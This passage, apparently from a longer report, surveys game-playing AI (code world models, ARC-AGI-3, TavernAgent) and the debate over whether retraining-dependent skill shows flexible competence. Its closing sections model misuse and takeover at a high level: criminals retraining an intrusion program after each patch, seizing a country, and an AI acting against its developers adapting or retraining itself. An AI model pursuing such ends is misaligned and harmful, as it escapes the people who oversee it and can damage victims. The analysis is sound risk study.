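| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 44% |
| TavernAgent, a network trained on this game | Not tested | 91% |

The three language models answered with little reasoning and a limit on length, so they might do better with more time. But they would have less time in a live game, where a late turn can require about a hundred operations in two minutes, and none of them answered within a second.

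The language models mostly lacked a way to calculate the fights. On 144 short-term choices, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62% to 97% when it could try out moves in a simulator, which played the next fight 256 times per trial. TavernAgent had the same simulator on these tasks. On choices that affected the rest of the game, TavernAgent relied on its trained policy and was right 75% of the time, compared with 54% for the best language model.

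### From rule text to tree search

If nobody has written a simulator for a new game, a language model can write one. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, developed a procedure for this at Google DeepMind:

1. Play five games with random legal moves and record every position, legal move and result.
2. Give the recordings and the written rules to a language model, and ask it for a Python program that lists the legal moves, applies a move, detects the end of the game and scores it.
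3. Turn each recorded step into a test. When the program fails one, send the error back to the language model and ask for a correction.
4. When the program passes every test, or the limit on requests runs out, use it for Monte Carlo tree search with 1,000 simulations per move.

The search uses no trained network. It estimates the value of a new position by playing ten random games from it or, in two of the games tested, with a formula that the language model also wrote. For games with hidden cards, the language model writes another function that guesses a hidden situation consistent with what the player has seen.

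Suppose someone uses this procedure for Pawn-sideways chess, and the first program omits the sideways moves. One recorded game contains a pawn move from d4 to e4. The program does not list it as legal, so the test fails, and the language model adds the missing rule. The search can now consider sideways moves at every depth.

The recorded games don't test rules that never come up in them. Five random games might include no stalemate, and then a program that scores stalemate wrongly would still pass every test.

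Lehrach and colleagues tried the method on ten games, including four they had invented so that no language model could have seen them in training. The opponent in the table below is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote the programs. As the opponent, it chooses its own moves, given the same rules and sample games. Quadranto and Hand of War have hidden information.

| Invented game | Average requests to the language model | Program's accuracy on new steps | Result against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
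|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 2.4 | 100% | Won 91% |
| Generalised chess | 5.2 | 100% | Won 100% |
| Quadranto | 6 | 100% | Won 83% |
| Hand of War | 144 | 98% | Won 34%, lost 59% |

In chess, players had to work out which moves were legal, and they lost if they made an illegal move or failed to answer. Gemini forfeited 189 of the 200 chess games this way, which makes the result less impressive. The tic-tac-toe result is better evidence of good play, because neither side forfeited any games.

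Lehrach and colleagues also matched their agent against the same search using each game's real rules. In generalised chess the agent won 67 games, lost 60 and drew 73, so its program was about as useful as the real rules. In backgammon it lost 185 of 200 games, although its program had predicted 99.9% of the test steps correctly. This result contradicts their statement that neither side clearly won in any of the fully visible games.

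*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines this gap between predicting a game accurately and playing it adequately. It also repeats the basic method on Connect Four, where search with a written program beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to one. All the paper's experiments cost about $2 in language model fees.

The method failed on gin rummy. After 500 requests, the program was correct on only three quarters of the test steps, and the agent forfeited 94% of its games against the search that used the real rules. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's long, multi-stage scoring procedure. Commercial video games contain many more procedures of this kind.

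According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how to teach smaller models to write these programs, tree search can start immediately if the program is correct. For a small new game, this removes the need for training, but the resulting play is only adequate. Lehrach and colleagues included no human players in their tests, and AlphaZero needed trained networks as well as search to become superhuman. A correct program could serve as the simulator for AlphaZero's kind of training. The language model would then do the programmer's work, but the agent would still need millions of practice games.

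### Games without written rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to *Schema* (2026), a system scores 100% only if it finishes every level in no more actions than a first-time human player. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the human earns about a quarter of the credit for that level.

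Scores rose quickly during the year. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game), which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It reached 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning. These runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000 respectively, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with the second harness.

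The second harness gave Astra no information about the games and only let it keep its own work, as a person would. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, still treats the difference as a reason to discount the higher score.

ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence of adaptability, since Astra's weights did not change while it played. But the testers were also new to the games, so the result doesn't show that Astra can outplay people who have practised a game for years, as AlphaZero could.

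Writing the rules as a program helped here too. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as code, check the code against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games by itself and 95% with this method. The comparison is somewhat generous, because the researchers reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. ARC Prize observed that Astra, without being told to, similarly summarised each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position.

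*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% from a smaller system, an open model running on one graphics processor for nine hours. The agents kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out, and did not train on the test games.

The very low scores in March may have had more to do with vision than with discovering rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as the puzzles allowed, using short lines of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, completed every level.

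### Coding agents that write players

A coding agent can write a separate program to play a game, which avoids the cost and delay of consulting a language model on every move. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave agents a description of a game, access to the game and an empty file. The finished program had to play without help from a language model.

One of the games was a dungeon game that its creator had never published. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra cleared it in 470 of 480 attempts (98%) on unseen dungeons. Each program took 0.5 to 1.1 hours to develop and cost about $15. Claude Fable 5's programs succeeded 85% of the time and cost about $73 each.

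When models had to write a program in one attempt from the description alone, even the best averaged no more than 27%. Being able to try the game added 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model.

In StarCraft II, GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs to play the hardest built-in opponent, which is allowed to cheat. Each program played 16 games, and they won 16, 5 and 12 of them, respectively. Fable 5's programs lost every game at that level. These are strong results against built-in opponents, but Huang and Xiao did not test the programs against expert human players.

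The programs could be as specialised as a trained network. Astra developed StarCraft programs against the strongest opponent that does not cheat, and they won at most one of six games against the hardest opponent, which cheats. Its programs for a version of Civilization won all 48 games in the setting they were written for, but only 74% of decided games in seven other settings. Writing a new program for a changed version of the game would probably be cheap, at least for the dungeon game.

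Coding agents do not yet write superhuman chess engines. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) measured the playing strength of engines that agents had written in many programming languages. The strongest reached about 2,096 Elo, well below grandmaster level.

Huang and Xiao cite a 2026 paper by Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan in which coding agents implemented AlphaZero's self-play training method for Connect Four. The trained player performed about as well as an existing Connect Four solver.

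### Twenty days to an expert Hearthstone player

The most ambitious example is TavernAgent, the specialised Hearthstone player. Ma and Wang had a team of language model agents build a simulator of the game and train a network in it. The agents used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Over 20 days they ran about 10,000 experiments and released 23 versions of the player. The human researcher sent 418 messages, mostly to request reports, set goals or settle unclear rules.

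The project used about 19,900 GPU-hours, of which only 1,900 went into training the released versions. Most of the rest went into experiments and abandoned attempts. Agents therefore reduced human work much more than computation.

TavernAgent learned with PPO against simulated opponents rather than through self-play. The opponents' armies were based on statistics from top human players, and the agents adjusted these armies to match the opponents TavernAgent met in real games. With equal training, the adjustment raised its first-place rate in simulation from 20.9% to 27.2%.

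The simulator needed constant correction to match the real game. Live games led to 184 fixes, including 35 to the rules and card behaviour and 73 to how the software represented the game for the network. In one experiment, looking ahead with copies of the game seemed to raise the rate of first places by 23.6 percentage points. The copies included the state of the random number generator, so the search had access to the actual results of future dice rolls. The gain disappeared once the agents fixed this.

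TavernAgent climbed from a rating of 6,000 to about 15,000 on the public ladder, entering the server's top 100. A person pressed the keys it named but made no decisions. Its average finish over its last 20 leaderboard records was 1.60, compared with 2.34 for the ten highest-rated players. This supports Ma and Wang's claim that it plays at the level of the server's best players. Twenty records are too few to establish that it is superhuman, especially since the players did not all face the same opponents.

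TavernAgent should adapt more easily to some rule changes because its network receives a numerical summary of each card's written rules. The network would therefore have some information about a new card, whereas OpenAI Five had none about a new hero. But the training system will not resume from a network trained under a different rule set, and each of the later training stages took about 310 million decisions. Blizzard, the game's publisher, changes the cards with every patch. Ma and Wang worked on only one patch, so they did not measure how much of the 20 days' work the next one would require.

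## What the need to retrain shows about flexible competence

Even TavernAgent, which took 20 days to build, would probably need more training after the next patch to stay among the best players. Some critics of AI take this need to retrain as a sign that superhuman skill at a game says little about an agent's ability to cope with the world. Their argument has three premises:

1. The skill an agent gains from massive self-play is tied to the rules it trained under.
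2. Acting effectively in the world, including dangerously, requires coping with changes that nobody foresaw.
3. More training of the same kind will not supply that ability.

If all three are true, beating the world champions at Dota 2 is poor evidence that similar training could produce an effective or dangerous AI system outside games. The fullest statements of this view are *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. Both were writing about intelligence, so applying their arguments to danger takes an extra step.

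### Marcus on what the programmers supplied

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as starting *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. Marcus disputes this. He writes an agent's abilities as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k, hardly any a, and would get everything else from e.

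AlphaZero is far from that. Its programmers supplied the tree search, the format of the board and the rules. For AlphaGo Zero they also added a procedure that exploits the symmetry of the Go board, which looks the same when rotated or reflected. They left this procedure out for chess, where the symmetry doesn't hold. Marcus argues that people who understood the games made these choices and the agent did not learn them.

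In his terms, a rule change makes part of e outdated, and programmers often have to rewrite r as well. OpenAI's surgery kept what the network had learned from e while engineers changed r by hand.

Marcus concluded that each version of AlphaZero has features that "lock the system to one particular realization of one particular game". A person who knows Go can play on a board of another shape, or point out where to play to lose territory. AlphaZero, he wrote, might need retraining from scratch for a new board size or a different goal, such as losing. He also saw no evidence that it could transfer what it had learned from one game to another.

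He proposes building in more knowledge, including representations of objects, causes and places. He admits that this half of his case is weaker, because nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many problems.

### Chollet on skill that data can buy

Chollet separates skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In people the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have been good at learning it. A program's skill is weaker evidence of efficient learning, because its developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

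He illustrates this with a table that stores situations and the right response to each. In a new situation, the program looks up the nearest stored one and uses its response. A made-up table for Pong could store the right paddle position for ball heights of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. When the ball arrives at 23, the program moves the paddle to 20 and is off by 3. If the table has an entry for every whole number, the error is never more than 0.5, and the program plays almost perfectly. If the rules then change so that the player has to avoid the ball, all 101 entries are wrong, and adding more entries from the old game would not help.

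Chollet thought that deep learning systems of the time, including OpenAI Five, worked much like this table. In his terms, they have robustness, the ability to handle new cases from a known range. Flexibility is the ability to handle situations the developers could not have foreseen, across a broad category of tasks and "without further human intervention". He allowed that later methods based on deep learning might achieve flexibility, but held that beating people at a known game could never demonstrate it.

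### The case for learning from experience

OpenAI drew a more optimistic lesson from Dota 2. It had expected to need new algorithmic ideas, but reported in 2019 that the fundamental improvement it needed was scale. It also presented the continuous training run as an achievement in transfer, since the agent had kept learning through large patches and changes to its own network. OpenAI described this as an open challenge for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) in other domains.

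Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) give the most general defence in *Reward is enough*. Silver had led the AlphaZero papers. *Reward is enough* makes two claims, and only the second conflicts with the sceptics' view. The first is that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, which is how AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with co-author Richard Sutton, introduces the paper. The second is a conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will in practice develop general intelligence if their environment is rich enough.

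The reasoning behind the conjecture goes roughly like this:

- An agent in a complex environment keeps meeting new circumstances. An animal that eats fruit may find a new tree every day, get injured or live through a drought.
- It gets more reward if it adapts quickly to each of them.
- If it can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward, any ability that the environment repeatedly demands must eventually appear.

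On this view, a rule change is one more event in a single long stream of experience, and an agent can learn how to adapt to such events.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the thesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism has some force, because if an agent fails to become flexible, a defender can always reply that its environment was not rich enough. Silver and colleagues do cite examples, including AlphaZero, but acknowledge that these are far narrower than the environments animals face. They also give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, the quantity Chollet cares about most.

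### Is the skill tied to the rules?

Later results support only part of what Marcus predicted about new goals and board sizes. He was right that a network cannot simply switch to losing on purpose, since Hex networks lost every game of misère Hex before fine-tuning. But they did not have to start from scratch. After fine-tuning, the 11×11 network won nearly all its games against a network trained only on misère Hex. One KataGo network can play on many board sizes. There is also evidence of transfer between games, since Gomoku networks gave a clear head start at Connect6.

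Marcus could reply that KataGo handles different boards because Wu designed a network that accepts them and then varied the board size in training. Both were human decisions, and they support his view that built-in structure determines what a network can learn.

The misère Hex result is harder to fit with Chollet's table. A table of good Hex moves would contain many bad moves for misère Hex and should give no head start. The network had evidently learned something more reusable than a list of responses. It still needed another 20 hours of training to use this knowledge in the new game, so the result is not evidence that the trained agent was flexible without retraining.

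People's skills are also tied to familiar goals, as one of Chollet's examples shows. Given a small number of points on a map, people are very good at finding a short route that visits them all. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. But people understand the new goal as soon as they hear it, which a Hex network cannot do.

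OpenAI Five also handled one change that it had not been trained for. In training, copies of the same network controlled all five heroes on a team, but at a public event in April 2019 it played alongside human teammates. OpenAI had expected this to need dedicated training and was surprised at how well it worked. However, OpenAI gave no measurements, and the rules of the game had not changed.

Chollet cites a different event as evidence of brittleness. He writes that within days of OpenAI Five's public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Berner and colleagues report that 29 of 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games between them, and that it lost about 1% of the games that were not abandoned. Both accounts can be true, since some teams must have won more than once. The low overall loss rate can mislead, because an agent that almost never loses to ordinary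 opponents can lose almost every game to one that has found a weakness, as KataGo did. But all these games were played under the training rules, so they provide evidence about robustness and little about rule changes.

The premise therefore holds for an agent with fixed weights and no search, especially when the goal changes. It is wrong if it means that what the agent learned is useless once the rules change.

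### Agents, algorithms and organisations

Part of the disagreement comes from using "flexible" for three different things:

- A flexible agent copes with a change while it is playing, without help from its developers.
- A flexible learning algorithm can produce a good agent for many different games, though each agent may be able to play only one.
- A flexible organisation notices that the game has changed, works out what to do and retrains its agent.

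AlphaZero is good evidence that a learning algorithm can be flexible. DeepMind's researchers used it on chess, shogi, Go and nine chess variants with few or no adjustments, but each resulting network specialized in one game.

Surgery is mainly evidence that the organisation was flexible. OpenAI's engineers decided which weights to keep, how fast to introduce each change and when to go back to an older copy. They removed Lich when his abilities changed too much. Berner and colleagues report that the team also adjusted the reward function slightly when game versions changed, and that many attempts at surgery failed. An agent adapting to version 7.20 by itself would not have had this help.

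Chollet distinguishes how well a system handles situations new to itself from how well it handles situations new to both the system and its developers. He notes that the two measures are the same if the developers count as part of the system. OpenAI Five adapted to patch 7.20 only if OpenAI is counted as part of the system, because on its own it had just an old policy that still played reasonably well.

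The learning algorithm, PPO, did some of the adapting, though. When Valve released a new version of the game, the team could often just install it and continue training. Once the network could run on the new version, PPO adapted the network's play to the changed rules without anyone explaining them.

The organisation does not have to consist of people either. Language model agents did most of the work of building TavernAgent. If software can detect a change, adapt the simulator and resume training, then the game agent and that software together might meet Chollet's condition of needing no further human intervention. Ma and Wang did not test this on a new patch.

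### Would more training help?

Even Silver and colleagues probably would not expect another million games of ordinary chess to prepare AlphaZero for Pawn-sideways chess. On their account, an agent develops the abilities its environment repeatedly requires, and ordinary chess never requires a player to adapt to new rules. They also have in mind an agent that keeps learning, whereas AlphaZero's weights stay fixed once training ends. The disagreement is over what happens when training is much more varied.

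OpenAI Five is a partial test of whether a changing environment teaches an agent to adapt, because its environment kept changing for ten months. If it learned to adapt, it should have recovered faster from later changes than from earlier ones of the same size, but OpenAI published no such comparison. SpireZero's long-trained copy adapted to an update no faster than a freshly made one. However, Silver and colleagues would not have predicted an improvement, because nearly all of the long-trained copy's experience came from one version of the game.

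Varying the rules during training works within limits, as KataGo shows. Chollet would class KataGo's ability to handle different rules as robustness, because Wu chose the range of rules in advance.

General language models are the most serious challenge to the premise. The ARC-AGI-3 paper, co-authored by Chollet (2026), presents its puzzle games as a test of "fluid adaptive efficiency on novel tasks". GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the better of its two harnesses, and it learned each game's rules while playing, as a flexible agent should.

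Astra also needed less experience when it reasoned more. ARC Prize reports that, with the standard software, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the highest setting. The highest setting cost about $26,000, compared with $48,000 for medium effort, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

Astra did not get this ability from playing one game against itself, so the result does not refute the premise as a narrow claim about playing more games under one set of rules. It does refute the broader claim that training on enormous amounts of data can only produce skills tied to that data.

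In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the system is impressive and sees it as vindicating his long-held view that AI needs symbolic models of the world. Astra wrote down each game's workings as logical rules in its own shorthand, which supports his claim that such models are useful. It gives less support to the remedy he proposed in 2018, because ARC Prize describes the shorthand as something Astra developed, not something programmers built in. Marcus adds that little is known about how the system works, so both conclusions are provisional. He calls the robustness of the ability "THE key question" and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

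Another possible reply is that the test leaves out most of what Chollet wanted to measure. In August 2025, ARC Prize wrote that "Intelligence is efficiency", and it measures efficiency by counting the actions a player takes in a game. It doesn't count Astra's training before the game, however long that was. Chollet's 2019 definition requires testers to control for prior knowledge and experience, because developers can use both to raise a system's skill. The ARC-AGI-3 games avoid language and specialised knowledge, which limits how much prior knowledge and experience help. Developers can still practise on the public games, though ARC Prize scored Astra on a separate set that it does not fully publish.

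The games may also be too narrow a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this objection to Chollet's approach in general, arguing that a benchmark built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. The paper also credits the approach with being hard to satisfy by accumulating training data. If a high score is weak evidence of general flexibility, the scores below 1% in March were also weak evidence that AI systems lacked it.

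Good results on these games can also depend on a lot of engineering. Frieder attributes the score of his smaller ARC-AGI-3 system to many complementary design and training choices. One of his submissions switched after six hours to weights improved by reinforcement learning. The system learned each game's rules without retraining, but human engineering did much to make that possible.

### What retraining requires

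Retraining can take the place of flexibility in an agent only if developers have a fast simulator of the new rules, a clear score, and enough time before the change matters. Dota 2 met all three conditions unusually well. The table compares it with a hypothetical kitchen robot that encounters a new type of cooker.

| | Dota 2 after a patch | A kitchen robot with a new cooker |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Valve's update is the new game, ready to run on thousands of machines | Someone has to model the cooker, the pans and the food |
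| Score | The game reports who won | Someone has to judge whether the meal and the kitchen are in good order |
| Time | OpenAI could postpone the update, and lost practice games did no harm | The first mistake may start a fire |

The simulator matters because these methods use so much experience. OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, at an average of 250 years per day. SpireZero recovered from one of its updates with about 3% of the experience that training from scratch would have needed. If the same share applied to OpenAI Five, adapting to a patch would take 1,350 years of play, or five to six days on OpenAI's machines. A thousand physical robots learning in real time, around the clock, would need about 16 months to gather that much experience.

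OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment", but thought the problem might be less serious than it sounds, because a robot hand it had trained entirely in simulation could turn a real block. Training in simulation helps when engineers can model the task well enough in advance, but after an unforeseen change they first have to find out what is different. Language models can now write simulators from a description of the rules, but someone still has to know the rules, and TavernAgent's simulator needed constant correction even though it copied an existing game.

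Clear scores are less common than they may seem. Berner and colleagues wanted their Dota 2 agent to maximise its chance of winning, but found they also had to reward things like collecting resources, which team members chose using their knowledge of the game. Outside games, it may not be obvious what counts as winning. Silver and colleagues suggest that occasional human inspection could provide the reward for a kitchen robot. The robot would then get a handful of scores a day, while the Dota 2 agent received rewards continuously in thousands of games. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reject the assumption that a single number can be the reward for every kind of intelligence.

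Current models may do worse on real work partly because such work lacks clear scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for its employees, although two of the six lead its index of AI capabilities. Marcus would expect this result, since he thinks recent models do best where answers can be verified. But real tasks differ from games in many other ways, so the result does not show that the lack of clear scores is the cause.

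The two sides use almost the same example of a situation that leaves no time to learn. Marcus describes a baby ibex on a cliff, which cannot safely learn by falling. Silver and colleagues describe a newborn gazelle that has to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. They conclude that some environments require innate knowledge, which natural agents get from evolution and artificial ones from their designers. An agent facing a change that is dangerous from the first moment must already be prepared or be able to work out a response immediately.

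### What harm requires

Even if effective action requires coping with unforeseen change, an AI system may not have to do this on its own. If people are using the system to cause harm, they can retrain it when conditions change, so it may need no more flexibility than OpenAI Five had.

In an invented example, a criminal group trains a narrow program to break into one widely used piece of software, but the manufacturer releases an update every 30 days that stops the program from working. The group installs each update on its own computers, just as OpenAI installed new versions of Dota 2. The updated software serves as the simulator, and the score is whether the program gets in. If retraining takes three days, the program works for 27 days out of every 30, or 90% of the time. In general, with T days between changes and R days of retraining, the program works for 1 − R/T of the time.

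Causing some kinds of harm requires much less than flexible competence. OpenAI Five beat the world champions eight days after its last update, and winning that match did not require it to handle the next update. Similarly, an attack that succeeds once can do lasting damage before conditions change.

The same formula shows how defenders could exploit the need to retrain. If the manufacturer changed its software every three days, the program would never be up to date. Valve did not design its patches to defeat OpenAI Five, but people under attack will look for changes that the attacker's system handles badly. They may also keep those changes secret, so the attacker has no copy to train on.

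The sceptical premise is much stronger for ambitious harm, such as taking control of a country. Nobody has an accurate simulator of how governments, companies and the public would respond. It might take months to learn whether a plan had worked, and opponents would keep adapting. Periodic retraining is poorly suited to such a task, so an agent would need something closer to the flexibility that Chollet describes.

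An AI system acting against its developers could not count on them to repair it after a change, the way OpenAI's engineers repeatedly repaired OpenAI Five. It would have to adapt without retraining or do the retraining itself. The agents that built TavernAgent did most of the work that retraining requires, but they had ample computing power and a person who settled unclear rules.

Even if a lack of flexibility makes deliberate large-scale harm less likely, it makes accidents more likely. The Atari agents whose scores collapsed when Blüml and colleagues made the games easier kept acting, with no sign in their behaviour that what they had learned no longer worked. A robot or a trading program with the same weakness could do damage because it failed to adapt. Marcus does not find the limits of current systems reassuring either. Because so little is known about how Astra works, he is less confident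 about what it can't do and "what new risks we may encounter", and he doubts that the world is ready.
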